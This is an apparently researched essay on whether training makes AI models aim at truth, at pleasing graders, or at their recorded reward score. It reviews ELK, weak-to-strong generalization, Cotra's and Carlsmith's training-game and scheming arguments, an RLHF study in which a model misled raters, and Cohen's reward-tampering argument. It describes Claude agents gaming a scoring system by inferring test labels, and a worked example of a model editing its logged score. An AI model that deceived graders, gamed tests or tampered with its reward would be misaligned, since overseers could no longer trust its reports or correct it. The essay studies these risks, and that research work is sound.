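Christiano and colleagues test training methods with a two-player game. One player proposes a method, and the other looks for a plausible situation in which it would produce the wrong reporter. One such situation is enough to reject the method, because they want a method that works however the model reasons. We therefore can't infer from their counterexamples how likely the human simulator is. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a method meeting this standard exists.

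If the simulator fails on questions that fool people, developers could train on some of those questions. To know the right answers, they ask a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. If the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of, the operator might exploit flaw 9 while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing happened. A reporter that simulated this observer would get the question wrong.

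But a reporter could simulate a better observer who checks all hundred flaws. That reporter would match the operator's labels and still fail if the vault's system later exploited a fact about transistors that no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the reporter could then simulate people who have such assistants. Christiano and colleagues worry that a large network may learn things in training that people could discover by ordinary science only with much more effort, so the network would still know things that people don't, however good their assistants were.

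A penalty on complexity would favour the human simulator over the translator if the predictor were large enough. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, but that model stays the same size as the predictor grows. The translator seems simpler because it needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones, but the dictionary grows with the predictor. If the predictor represents a room as atoms or physical fields, for example, the rule for counting the people in it could be very long.

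A penalty on computing time does somewhat better. The translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to run the human model's reasoning for each question. But if the predictor has, say, 10¹³ variables, looking up even one fact might mean reading a great many of them, and the training questions might need only easy human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less decisive than the others, since cleverly chosen training questions could make human reasoning slow enough for the penalty to favor the translator.

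The case for a goal of truth assumes that connecting an ordinary question-answering model's estimate of the truth to its output is a small change. That is plausible when the model's concepts are close to ours. A linear probe is a very simple mapping from a model's internal activations to a classification, and probes do separate true from false on many simple statements. Nobody has shown that the mapping stays this simple for facts that the model understands and people do not.

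**Rewards for answers that vary.** The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in an early 2022 contest for new methods, according to its *ELK prize results*. One family of proposals starts from two situations with identical videos, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The simulator has to give the same answers in both situations, but the translator's answers differ. Developers could therefore reward a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state.

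A reporter can earn that reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. Suppose a person who saw the video would think a theft 10% likely. The reporter could pick arbitrary digits from the predictor's state and answer "stolen" whenever they fall in the lowest tenth of their range. Its answers would then depend on the state, but not on whether the diamond was stolen. Some entrants proposed rewarding only variation that is useful to another model, but a reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check.

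Newer work has taken up another idea from the contest, learning from evaluators of different quality. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells the model how good the oversight behind each training example was, then asks for an ideal evaluator's answer when people use the model. The Alignment Research Center had objected to similar schemes because a model trained on a series of increasingly careful evaluators might learn to simulate one slightly more careful than any of them, who still misses some tampering. Marking each example with the evaluator's place in the series rules out a single fixed simulation. But the model may then learn how the data for each place was produced, and nothing in training determines what it does for a place that no real evaluator filled.

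### Other wrong reporters

A reporter can fail without representing the labellers at all. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a reply on an AI safety forum about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), argues that the name "human simulator" misleads people into thinking the reporter wants to look good. It argues that with perfect labels, "figure out the answer" is simpler than "predict what people think", because predicting people's answers takes the same reasoning plus an extra step. The danger is that the reporter does its own reasoning from the video rather than consulting the predictor. Whatever its goal, it would then miss the hidden theft because it can't solve the problem.

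*ELK Proposal* describes a stranger case from Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. A system could compute what several extra, imaginary cameras in the vault would show, and have a simulated person judge from all of them. Its answers would be right in training and often right where the real camera fails, but wrong when a theft would not show up on the imaginary cameras either. The system would neither translate what the predictor knows nor report what the actual labellers would conclude.

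When the labels are perfect, these examples weaken the case for a goal of matching them, because too many other reporters fit the labels equally well. Fewer fit when the labels contain predictable mistakes. A reporter that reasons for itself has no particular tendency to repeat those mistakes, so it fits the labels less well than one that does. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* accepts that the more human biases show through in the data, the more likely the model is to learn to predict what people think. So the case depends mostly on whether models learn their labellers' mistakes.

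### Strong models with weaker supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using a small language model as the labeller. They trained the small model on true labels and had it label new questions. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same large model on true labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

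share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling. A student that copied every one of the supervisor's labels would also score 60%, and so would recover none of the gap.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors. Across 22 sets of questions about language, ethics and common sense, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered anywhere from almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors to more than 40% when the two models were close in size. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, they usually recovered only about 10%.

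The students also copied their supervisors' mistakes. In many cases, a student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, they must share a mistake on at least 10%. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks. Burns and colleagues connect this copying to the human simulator, and note that with unlimited data, simply fitting the labels should lead to perfect imitation.

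Yet larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the label, reduced the copying further. For the largest student and the smallest supervisor, the term raised the typical share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few cases, the student's answers matched the truth more often than they matched the labels it had learned from.

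A student that doesn't copy its supervisor's mistakes may still aim to match the labels. If it can't predict the mistakes, as when they are random, it does best by giving the true answer. Copying mistakes doesn't prove that a student aims at the labels either, since it may have picked up habits that happen to produce the same errors. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to use questions where the student knows the right answer and can demonstrably predict the supervisor's mistake.

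Burns and colleagues give a reason to expect models to copy more of their labellers' errors when the labellers are people than when they are small language models. Pretraining text contains a lot about people's beliefs and mistakes but little about the errors of small models, so human mistakes should be easier to imitate. Burns and colleagues also ran tests with artificial errors, and the student models did worse when the errors were easier to copy.

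### What decides which mistakes carry over

A student can beat a teacher whose labels it is trained to fit. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tries to explain this by what each model knows that the other doesn't. For example, a student that would score 60% on its own can learn from a teacher that scores 70% and end at 75% if the two get different questions right. The experiments paired four teachers of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion, on 15 of the tasks that Burns and colleagues had used.

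Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove that the student's expected gain over the teacher is tied to its misfit, meaning how far its predictions differ from the teacher's. A student that matches the teacher's labels perfectly therefore can't do better than the teacher.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reduces the question to linear regression, with a student that has the same capacity as its teacher and trains until it fits the teacher's labels exactly. Even this student can do better than its teacher on new inputs, but only if it has seen few enough examples. In the simplest case, 100 independent examples are too many for a linear model with 100 adjustable numbers, because fitting them exactly makes it identical to a teacher of the same kind, including the teacher's mistakes.

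In a language model, pretraining supplies much of what the student knows beyond the labels. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a weaker model's labels to train hundreds of Pythia and OLMo checkpoints (copies of a model saved during pretraining). Early checkpoints failed to outperform the weaker model, but later ones succeeded, after a fairly sharp transition. Success also correlated with how far a model represented concepts as linear directions in its activations, the property that truth probes rely on.

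Their mathematical model shows where the improvement stops. Let d be the distance between the student's parameters and the correct ones. If pretraining has brought the student close enough to start with, the pull towards the correct parameters is at least

μd² − φd,

where μ measures how strongly the task itself guides learning and φ is a bound on the supervisor's systematic bias. This is positive only while d is larger than φ/μ. Training on biased labels therefore improves the student until it is about φ/μ away from the correct answer, and after that the guarantee runs out. Halving the bias halves the remaining distance. Taking more examples from the same supervisor does not reduce it.

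*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) analyses a setting in which a student learns only the part of its supervisor's errors that its own representation of the inputs can express. Equally accurate supervisors can therefore produce students of different quality, and a less accurate supervisor may be the better teacher if its errors follow a pattern the student doesn't represent. On this account, human errors are likely to carry over, because models that learn from human text represent human opinions well.

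New questions can make the inherited mistakes worse. *Trust Functions* (2026), citing earlier studies, reports that a weak teacher's confidently wrong labels can completely disrupt a student's learning when the questions differ from those the teacher learned on. It proposes learning which of the teacher's labels to trust.

The largest recent gains came from AI agents doing the research. In 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine Claude agents try to improve how a Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised one with four billion. The models' task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at best 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% after 800 hours of combined work. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some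 exploited this by picking lucky random seeds or working out test labels from the scores, so the 97% figure may be somewhat inflated. The best method carried over to new datasets in mathematics and programming.

One of the agents' other methods, which recovered 78%, treats the supervisor's mistakes as something to estimate. It first asks the strong model, before any training, which reply it prefers. It then estimates how often the supervisor errs on questions of each kind and combines the two by Bayes' rule. Say the strong model gives reply A a probability of 0.8 and the supervisor picks B. If the supervisor errs on 40% of such questions, the probability of A becomes

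(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73,

so the method keeps favouring A. If the supervisor errs on only 5%, the probability falls to about 0.17, and the label prevails. The student trains on these corrected probabilities, so copying the supervisor's mistakes no longer lowers its loss as much.

This correction depends on the strong model having clear preferences of its own. When Wen and colleagues tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to override many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting those preferences was too crude, because the model had to choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first.

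## The case that it produces a goal of pleasing the grader

A model can only predict a labeller's mistake, but it can influence a grader's verdict, because the grader reads the answer before rating it. Suppose the peanut question goes to a paediatrician who missed the 2017 guidelines. A model that aims at the truth writes "start now" and gets a low rating. A model that aims at her approval writes "keep peanut out" or, if it expects to persuade her, writes "start now" with an account of the 2015 trial that changes her mind. It picks whichever answer she is likely to rate higher, and it might pick differently for another grader.

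### What Cotra and Carlsmith argue

Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, with rewards that depend heavily on human judgement. Alex becomes able to do scientific research by itself. Cotra infers that Alex would also understand how it was trained, including the psychology of its human raters, because it has so much contact with them during training. This understanding is usually called situational awareness. She compares Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect grades.

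Alex could be honest, or it could work out what its graders will rate most highly and do that, which Cotra calls playing the training game. The two usually lead to the same answer. But graders have some false beliefs, and when Alex knows that a belief is false, honesty earns it less reward. Cotra writes that if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s and Alex had discovered that the Earth orbits the Sun, it would probably have received more reward for lying about it. Milder forms of playing the training game include seeming kinder or more hardworking than it is, and putting its effort into the parts of a task that graders notice.

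Playing the game well therefore never earns less than honesty and sometimes earns more. Honesty could earn as much only if training contained no situation in which Alex could detect that dishonesty would earn more. Friedl and colleagues later proved something similar for a model that earns the highest possible reward in every environment. Cotra's argument is about real training, and she assumes that the company takes only basic precautions. She also argues that a model trained this way would eventually try to seize control, but her argument about ratings doesn't depend on that.

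*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls a model a training-gamer if it understands the process that grades and updates it and aims at some part of that process. Such a model is like an engineer who works for good performance reviews rather than good widgets. The engineer might want good reviews for their own sake or as a way to get a raise and a nicer house. Approval is the final goal only in the first case. Carlsmith uses the term "schemer" for a model that seeks reward in order to gain power later. He puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware model that is somewhat better than humans and has had standard training.

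Carlsmith accepts that the training method doesn't settle which goal a model learns, since a model can earn reward without caring about it. He still finds a goal close to reward a natural guess, partly because such a goal leads to rewarded behaviour and partly because developers can train against many of the alternatives. If a model is driven by curiosity, for example, they can put it in situations where following its curiosity earns nothing, and training will weaken the drive, but no such situation exists for a model that aims at the reward itself.

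It is also unclear which grader the model would want to please. A model trained in 2023 might aim for answers the 2023 graders would have approved, even after the developer replaced them, or for answers the current graders approve. Carlsmith thinks the second is more likely, because further training penalises a model that keeps to the old standard. A model might even care about what imagined graders would think of its answer. Such a model would be close to the human simulator, and would have no obvious reason to try to influence the real grader.

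### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris turned this kind of argument into a general method in December 2025, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They start from cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a model that affect what it does. A pattern has influence to the extent that the model would act differently without it. One way to measure this in a given situation is

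influence = KL(model without the pattern ‖ model),

where KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, in this case the distributions over the model's possible actions. If removing the pattern changes nothing, its influence is zero.

The next step is to draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The essay's example is a coding model whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. For an answerer, the main path through the graph would be

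answer → verdict → reward → influence → later effects of that influence.

The arrow from reward to influence represents training, which strengthens the patterns that led to a rewarded answer. To predict whether training will favour a pattern, one works out what answers the pattern would produce, then follows the arrows to see how much those answers increase the pattern's influence.

If the pattern pursues some result, a shortcut is to find that result on the graph. In this simple graph, answers affect influence only through reward, so a pattern that always gets the highest reward also gains the most influence. The verdict comes one step before the reward, and a pattern that pursues it does equally well as long as nothing else affects the reward. In Amazon's training, long answers lost reward even if they were right, so a model that pursued only the verdict would have done slightly worse than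 one that pursued reward.

A model that aims at the truth loses reward wherever the grader is wrong. In the coding example, a model that wants to pass only the correct tests scores lower than one that also passes the faulty tests and impresses the reward model. Mallen and Shlegeris count this against the developer's intended goal, but they don't think it rules that goal out. Schemers, which want something their influence would later bring about, can also earn the highest reward, as can models with mixtures of narrow motives that together cover every training situation.

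To say which of these training would produce, the method needs the implicit prior. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the whole calculation to Bayesian updating, with selection as the evidence. A simplified formula, which is not in their essay, shows how the two parts combine. Let Δ be the average reward that a grader-pleasing pattern earns above a truth-telling one, and let T be the amount of training. If each pattern grows in proportion to what it earns, then

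odds of pleasing over truth-telling = starting odds × e^(ΔT).

Suppose the grader is predictably wrong on 10 questions in 100. The truth-teller earns 0.90 on average and the pleaser 1.00, so Δ is 0.1. If truth-telling starts out a thousand times as influential as pleasing the grader, the two become equally influential when T reaches about 69. If the grader is predictably wrong on only 1 question in 1,000, this happens when T reaches about 6,900. The effect of the grader's mistakes therefore depends on how common they are, how long training lasts and where the model started.

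A flawed reward might also change a model's beliefs instead of its goal. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a well-meaning model that loses reward because it refuses to hardcode the answer to a faulty test. Training might then teach it that developers want hardcoded answers. Similarly, a question-answering model that keeps losing reward for "start now" might come to believe that the user wants the traditional advice. It would give the same answers as a model trying to please the grader until someone convinced it that the user wanted the truth.

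### Reward, return or continued use

Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026 by Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where he works, extends the list of goals. A fitness-seeker is a model whose final goal is influence in deployment (when people put the model to use) or one of the close causes of that influence. The category includes models that care about the score a reward model would give, so it covers a goal of pleasing the grader. Mallen sees no special reason to expect reward-seekers over other kinds of fitness-seeker.

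A model that seeks reward on the episode tries to get a high reward for a set of actions that are rewarded together. An episode can be just part of a conversation. If a developer has a model answer a question and then check its own answer, with a separate reward for the check, those are two episodes. The model could persuade a grader to accept a false answer in the first and honestly report the error in the second, because each episode is rewarded separately.

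**Return on the action.** This model cares only about the rewards that follow a single action, which reinforcement learning adds up as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. Language models usually get one reward at the end. With no discounting, every step then has the same return, equal to the reward for the episode, and the two goals lead to identical behaviour. They separate if the developer adds an approval score for one step, such as the search for sources before an answer. A model that cares about return on the action will search in the way that earns this approval, even if a different search would have helped the final answer more.

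A model whose goal is continued use aims to be the one that does the work after release, and will give up reward for that. It is ultimately trying to satisfy whoever decides which model to release, so it may please the grader only because low scores would put its release at risk.

In theory, a test can distinguish the last kind from the other two. Developers truthfully offer a high reward for something they plainly don't want, such as a dangerous answer to a medical question. A model that wants reward takes the offer, even if it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency away, while a model that wants continued use declines. The test fails if the model doesn't believe the offer, and Redwood Research warns that training against such tests could teach models to disbelieve the offers. Such training could also remove the models that take the offer and leave the ones that seek continued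 use, which are harder to detect.

After release there may be no grader to please. A reward-seeking model might still act as though it were in training, in case its answers are being graded. Mallen thinks training could favour this, since a model loses reward if it stops trying to please the grader whenever it wrongly believes nobody is grading. If the model didn't act this way, its other motives, good or bad, would have more influence on its answers once it was confident that nobody was scoring them.

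### Answers that persuade the people who rate them

Most of this reasoning is theoretical. The best-known experiment on whether ratings teach a model to persuade is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, from September 2024. In its question-answering task, a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it.

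The researchers tried two reward models for training this model, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and one to general preferences between chatbot replies. Then 35 paid raters judged the answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after the training. The raters could read the passage, had three minutes for each question, and earned twice as much for a correct judgement.

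In a separate programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each program. The researchers chose this because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only 2.4 simple tests on average. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
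| Raters' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how flawed rewards change a model's behaviour, reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. The trained model invented statistics that raters found convincing and argued for wrong answers more consistently than before. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. The raters used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't being lazy.

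*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) re-examined the code and changed what these results mean. It found that neither reward model was given the passage that the arguments it scored were about, so neither could have distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. The model in training was given only the start of the passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, that was too little to settle the answer in 86–88% of cases, so the model couldn't learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model picked the same letter about 98% of the time.

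Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with the general reward model, this time giving both models the whole passage, using a newer Llama model and having it reason before choosing. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Most of the gain came from showing the whole passage, because accuracy stayed close to chance when they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes. The original study's first author replied that the judges in an earlier study didn't see the full passage either. But Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other help, including a tool that verified quotations.

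Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, the version with the task-specific reward model or the programming task. In the programming task, the length limit cut off about a third of the problems, which is a less serious fault. So the original study still shows that a model trained to convince a grader who can't check its answers may also become more convincing to people who can, at least when they have three minutes to do it. It doesn't show that ordinary training on ratings has this effect. The corrected experiment also doesn't show that the model came to aim at the truth. Once the grader could see the passage, being right was a good way to win approval, so a model aiming at either truth or approval would have improved.

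Other evidence suggests that training on ratings rewards some misleading habits. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating after such training, an increase of 48%. On a marketplace benchmark, the same training produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with statements that are literally true). A grader who only checks whether each sentence is true would miss the paltering.

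Raters may also reward agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of human preference data from Anthropic, which found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Chandna and colleagues accept that products have learned to mislead people in this way, but they attribute it to training on feedback from users, who may not reward the same things as paid raters.

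A model can have a habit of flattery without any idea of a grader. A reward-seeking model represents the grading process and acts on its beliefs about it, so changing those beliefs would change its answers. None of these studies tested whether it does. Højmark and colleagues did test this in 2026 with successive versions of OpenAI's o3, and later versions sided with the grader more often.

### What could keep training from getting there

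Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model tries, so a trick that the model never tries adds nothing to Δ in the formula above. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without attempting some of the tricks that would have earned them reward. A model that loses reward for a crude trick early in training may also never discover the subtle version that would have worked.

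This seems more reassuring for elaborate exploits, such as altering the grading software, than for flattery. People's writing contains a lot of agreement and false confidence, so a model will produce some of both by chance. A model that understands its graders also doesn't need to discover each trick separately. When it meets a new kind of task and already knows what would score well, training strengthens whatever motive led it to act on that knowledge. But this can happen only if such a motive already has some influence.

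Pretraining may favour honesty from the start. Mallen and Shlegeris write that pretraining still strongly influences the behaviour of current models, even after reinforcement learning. They add that an intended motive could have an advantage if developers make it very salient, for instance by describing it in a document about how the model should behave. But they expect the effect of imitation to shrink as developers use more reinforcement learning. Simplicity might work against honesty too, because a single goal of scoring well covers every task, including those where an honest model would have to make an exception to its honesty to earn full marks.

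Cotra is sceptical of any defence that relies on the model starting out honest. She argues that it would be risky to bet that deep learning is powerful enough to produce a model that transforms science but too weak to make that model dishonest when honesty consistently earns less reward. Her argument is persuasive when honesty often loses a lot of reward. It is less persuasive when grading mistakes are rare, because even a strong training method may have too few examples to overcome an honest start.

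Developers can make the graders' mistakes rarer by hiring more careful graders. Cotra replies that the model would then learn to manipulate the careful graders, and that a few remaining opportunities are enough to make the training game the better strategy. But it would be only slightly better. By the simplified formula, if the reward to be gained from the grader's mistakes falls a hundredfold, pleasing the grader needs a hundred times as much training to catch up.

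Another option, called inoculation prompting, is to keep the grader and change what the developer asks for. If the grader follows the 2005 textbook, the developer can say so in the training prompt and ask for the answer that is correct according to the textbook. "Keep peanut out" is then an honest response, and a model that follows instructions earns full reward. Redwood Research considers this one reason why fitness-seekers are far from certain to appear, because a model with the intended motive can then earn close to the highest possible reward. After training, developers can remove the instruction and ask the plain question. If the model still gives the textbook's answer, that is evidence that the training has gone wrong.

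In 2022 Cotra had already considered changing a model's instructions, among other simple measures, and argued that this would change how the model pursues a high score but wouldn't stop it from pursuing one. Her objection applies most clearly to mistakes that nobody has noticed, since a developer can't describe those in a prompt. A broader instruction, such as "give whatever answer will score highest", would cover them. But a model that follows that instruction and a model that wants a high score would behave identically throughout training.

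## The case that it produces a goal about the recorded score

Even a perfect verdict reaches the training process as a number, and a model could aim at that number instead of the verdict. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably do this. Their argument is about agents that see their rewards and plan ahead, which most question-answering models don't do, so only parts of it apply to them.

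### The box and the camera

The example has a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The box is always right, which removes the problem of faulty grading. A developer points a camera at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Nobody gives the agent a model of the world, so it has to learn from experience which actions raise the reward. For a question-answering model, the box could show 1 when an answer is true and 0 when it is false. "Keep peanut out" would then get a 0 even if every doctor in 2005 agreed with it.

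Michael Cohen explains the next step in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Two hypotheses account for the agent's past rewards. The distal model is that reward equals the number on the box, which tracks the state of the world. The proximal model is that reward equals the number the camera reads. If bₜ is the number on the box at time t and cₜ is the number the camera reads, then

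distal: rₜ = bₜ

proximal: rₜ = cₜ.

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, bₜ and cₜ are equal and both models predict every reward perfectly. The data therefore have the same probability under each, and Bayes' rule gives

P(distal | data) / P(proximal | data) = P(distal) / P(proximal).

A million more examples of the same kind would not change the relative odds of the possible goals. In CoinRun, reaching the coin and running right also fit the training equally well, but the researchers could distinguish them by moving the coin, and the developer here has no equivalent way to do so.

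The agent can break the tie with an experiment, but only in favor of the proximal model. Suppose the box shows 0.3 and the agent holds a sheet of paper marked 0.9 in front of the camera. It receives a reward of 0.9, which refutes the distal model. No experiment could refute the proximal model in the same way, because everything the agent learns about its reward comes through the camera. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a failure to separate a message from what the message is about.

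Developers could try holding up the paper themselves during training and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count". Cohen replies that the proximal model then becomes "reward is what the camera reads while nobody is pressing the button", which also fits all the data. Similarly, if a developer finds corrupted scores in an answerer's training data and restores the right ones, the data still fit "reward is the score after corrections". But each fix makes the proximal model more complicated and leaves the distal model unchanged. Cohen wants researchers to find out whether enough fixes could stop an agent from considering the proximal model.

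### Why an agent that plans would run the test

An agent that plans has a reason to find out which model is right, because they recommend different actions. Let p be the probability it gives the proximal model, g the extra reward it could get each time by controlling the number, N the number of rewards still to come, and k the reward it gives up by testing. Roughly, the test is worth running if

p × g × N > k.

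Suppose p is one in a thousand, g is 0.2 and running the test means giving up one full reward. The expected gain is only 0.002 with ten rewards to come, so the agent shouldn't run it, but with a million to come the gain is 200 and it should. Cohen gives the example of an agent that finds one hypothesis a billion times less likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. If no reward is larger than 1, the agent could expect to gain at most five billionths of a reward.

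Once the test has ruled out the distal model, the agent chooses actions for their effect on the number the camera reads. In a summary of the paper for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter extend the conclusion to any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions and can interfere with its own feedback.

### What the argument assumes

The paper makes six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent:

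1. It forms hypotheses about its environment, including where reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it weighs what a test could teach it against the cost.
3. It has no large built-in bias towards the distal model.
4. Testing between the two models costs little.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out some achievement, an agent with enough kinds of action available can probably manage it. The achievement that matters here is lasting control of the number.
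6. It can probably beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four lead to the test, and so to a goal about the number. The other two concern whether the agent could then protect the number from people who want to stop the agent. They depend more on the agent's abilities and access than on how it learned, so I leave them out of the comparison below, whose entries are my own estimates.

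| Assumption | Learns offline from a fixed file | Learns by reinforcement, then stays fixed | Keeps learning in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms hypotheses about its reward | no need to | possible | likely, if scores teach it new tasks |
| Weighs the value of a test | no | rarely | yes, if it plans over many answers |
| No large bias towards the distal model | uncertain | uncertain | uncertain |
| Cheap test | none available | only with access to the scoring system | more likely |

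The third assumption is uncertain in every column because it depends on what the model already knows. Cohen thinks it would fail for a chess program. "I get reward for winning" is a short description of such a program's world, while the proximal model also includes a planet, a computer on it and a record of who won. If each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's starting probability, thirty extra bits would make the proximal model initially about a billion times less likely than the shorter description. For an agent that already has to understand computers and cameras for its work, the proximal model might need only ten extra bits, which would make it about a thousand times less likely.

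Language models are trained on a lot of text about computers and exams, so "my score is a number in a file" should be easy for them to represent. But the same text also describes scores as a way to measure whether answers are right, which could favour the distal model. I don't see how to tell from the argument alone which effect is larger.

An answerer trained offline to imitate a file of labels receives no reward and takes no actions during training, so it has no hypotheses about reward to test. Cohen expects an advanced imitation learner simply to imitate, and says that ideally developers would stick with that method. The ambiguity can return with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a goal from people's recorded behaviour and then pursues it. The people who wrote the answers may have been trying to be right, or trying to get human-looking answers entered into the machine.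 The records fit both explanations, although Cohen thinks a system might be more inclined to dismiss the second from the start.

In reinforcement learning, the model's answers do affect the reward, but the model normally never sees it. A model that tampered with its score in one episode wouldn't remember the result in the next, except through the change that training made to its weights. Most question-answering episodes also give a single reward at the end, so the model couldn't use the result of an experiment later in the same episode. Cohen accepts that the fourth assumption can fail for short-sighted agents, because an experiment takes up a larger share of the time they care about.

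Training could still favour tampering without any test. If a few answers happen to raise the number that training uses as the reward, such answers become more common, whether or not the model had a hypothesis about reward. But the model would need some way to reach that number. A model that can only write a five-token answer in a marked box can't alter its score, but an agent that runs commands on the same computer as the grader might be able to.

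Cohen's best example of learning in use is an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it must use the first few rounds of each game to work out what raises the score, then use the rest to raise it. A comparable question-answering model might be an assistant that moves to a new client every week and adjusts after seeing a rating for each answer. It has many more ratings ahead of it and needs theories about what causes them. Cohen expects agents that never see rewards after release to be of limited use in some settings, so developers may have a commercial reason to build agents that do see them, which his argument fits best.

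Even this kind of agent might not run the test. Cohen has designed a theoretical one that violates the second assumption. For each plan, it considers several models that fit its experience and assumes the worst outcome that any of them predicts. If every plan looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act instead. It has never put paper in front of the camera, so at least one of its models would probably predict a bad result.

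### Which number the goal would be about

The box and the camera are only two of the places where the number appears. The program that reads the digits also produces a number, and a wire carries it to the agent. Cohen says one could think of a whole class of such proximal models. The paper's argument rules out the box but doesn't distinguish between the later numbers. The agent could run more tests, but once it is nearly certain of full reward, it has little to gain from a risky experiment such as taking its own computer apart. So the argument supports a goal about some number close to the agent but doesn't determine which one.

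An answerer's recorded score is similarly ambiguous, because the log and the training update hold separate copies of it. Mallen and Shlegeris use this case in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* to show that training can strengthen or weaken a goal, depending on how the model pursues it.

Suppose a model's goal is a high score in the log. It writes sixteen answers to the peanut question, and the label is now the correct one, "no, start now". Twelve answers match it. In the other four, the model writes "keep peanut out" and uses a file tool to change the logged score from 0 to 1. The log then shows sixteen perfect scores. But the training update uses the original scores, which average 0.75, so each of the twelve right answers gets a push of +0.25 and each of the other four gets −0.75. Training therefore makes the model less likely to give the wrong answer and edit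 the log again.

Suppose the model can't edit the log, or finds it harder than answering correctly. Its best way to raise the logged score is then to give the right answer, which also raises the number used in the update. Training therefore strengthens a goal about the logged score, even though the log has no effect on the update. Mallen and Shlegeris describe the task as a shared cause of the two numbers. If the model changed only the log, training would not strengthen the goal.

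So the same goal can do well early in training and badly later, when the model has more tools or more skill. If the model first learns to edit the log after training has stopped, no update will discourage it. The goal can also persist during training if the model answers correctly and then edits the log as a precaution. The edit doesn't change the update, so training won't discourage it unless the model edits the log instead of working out the answer.

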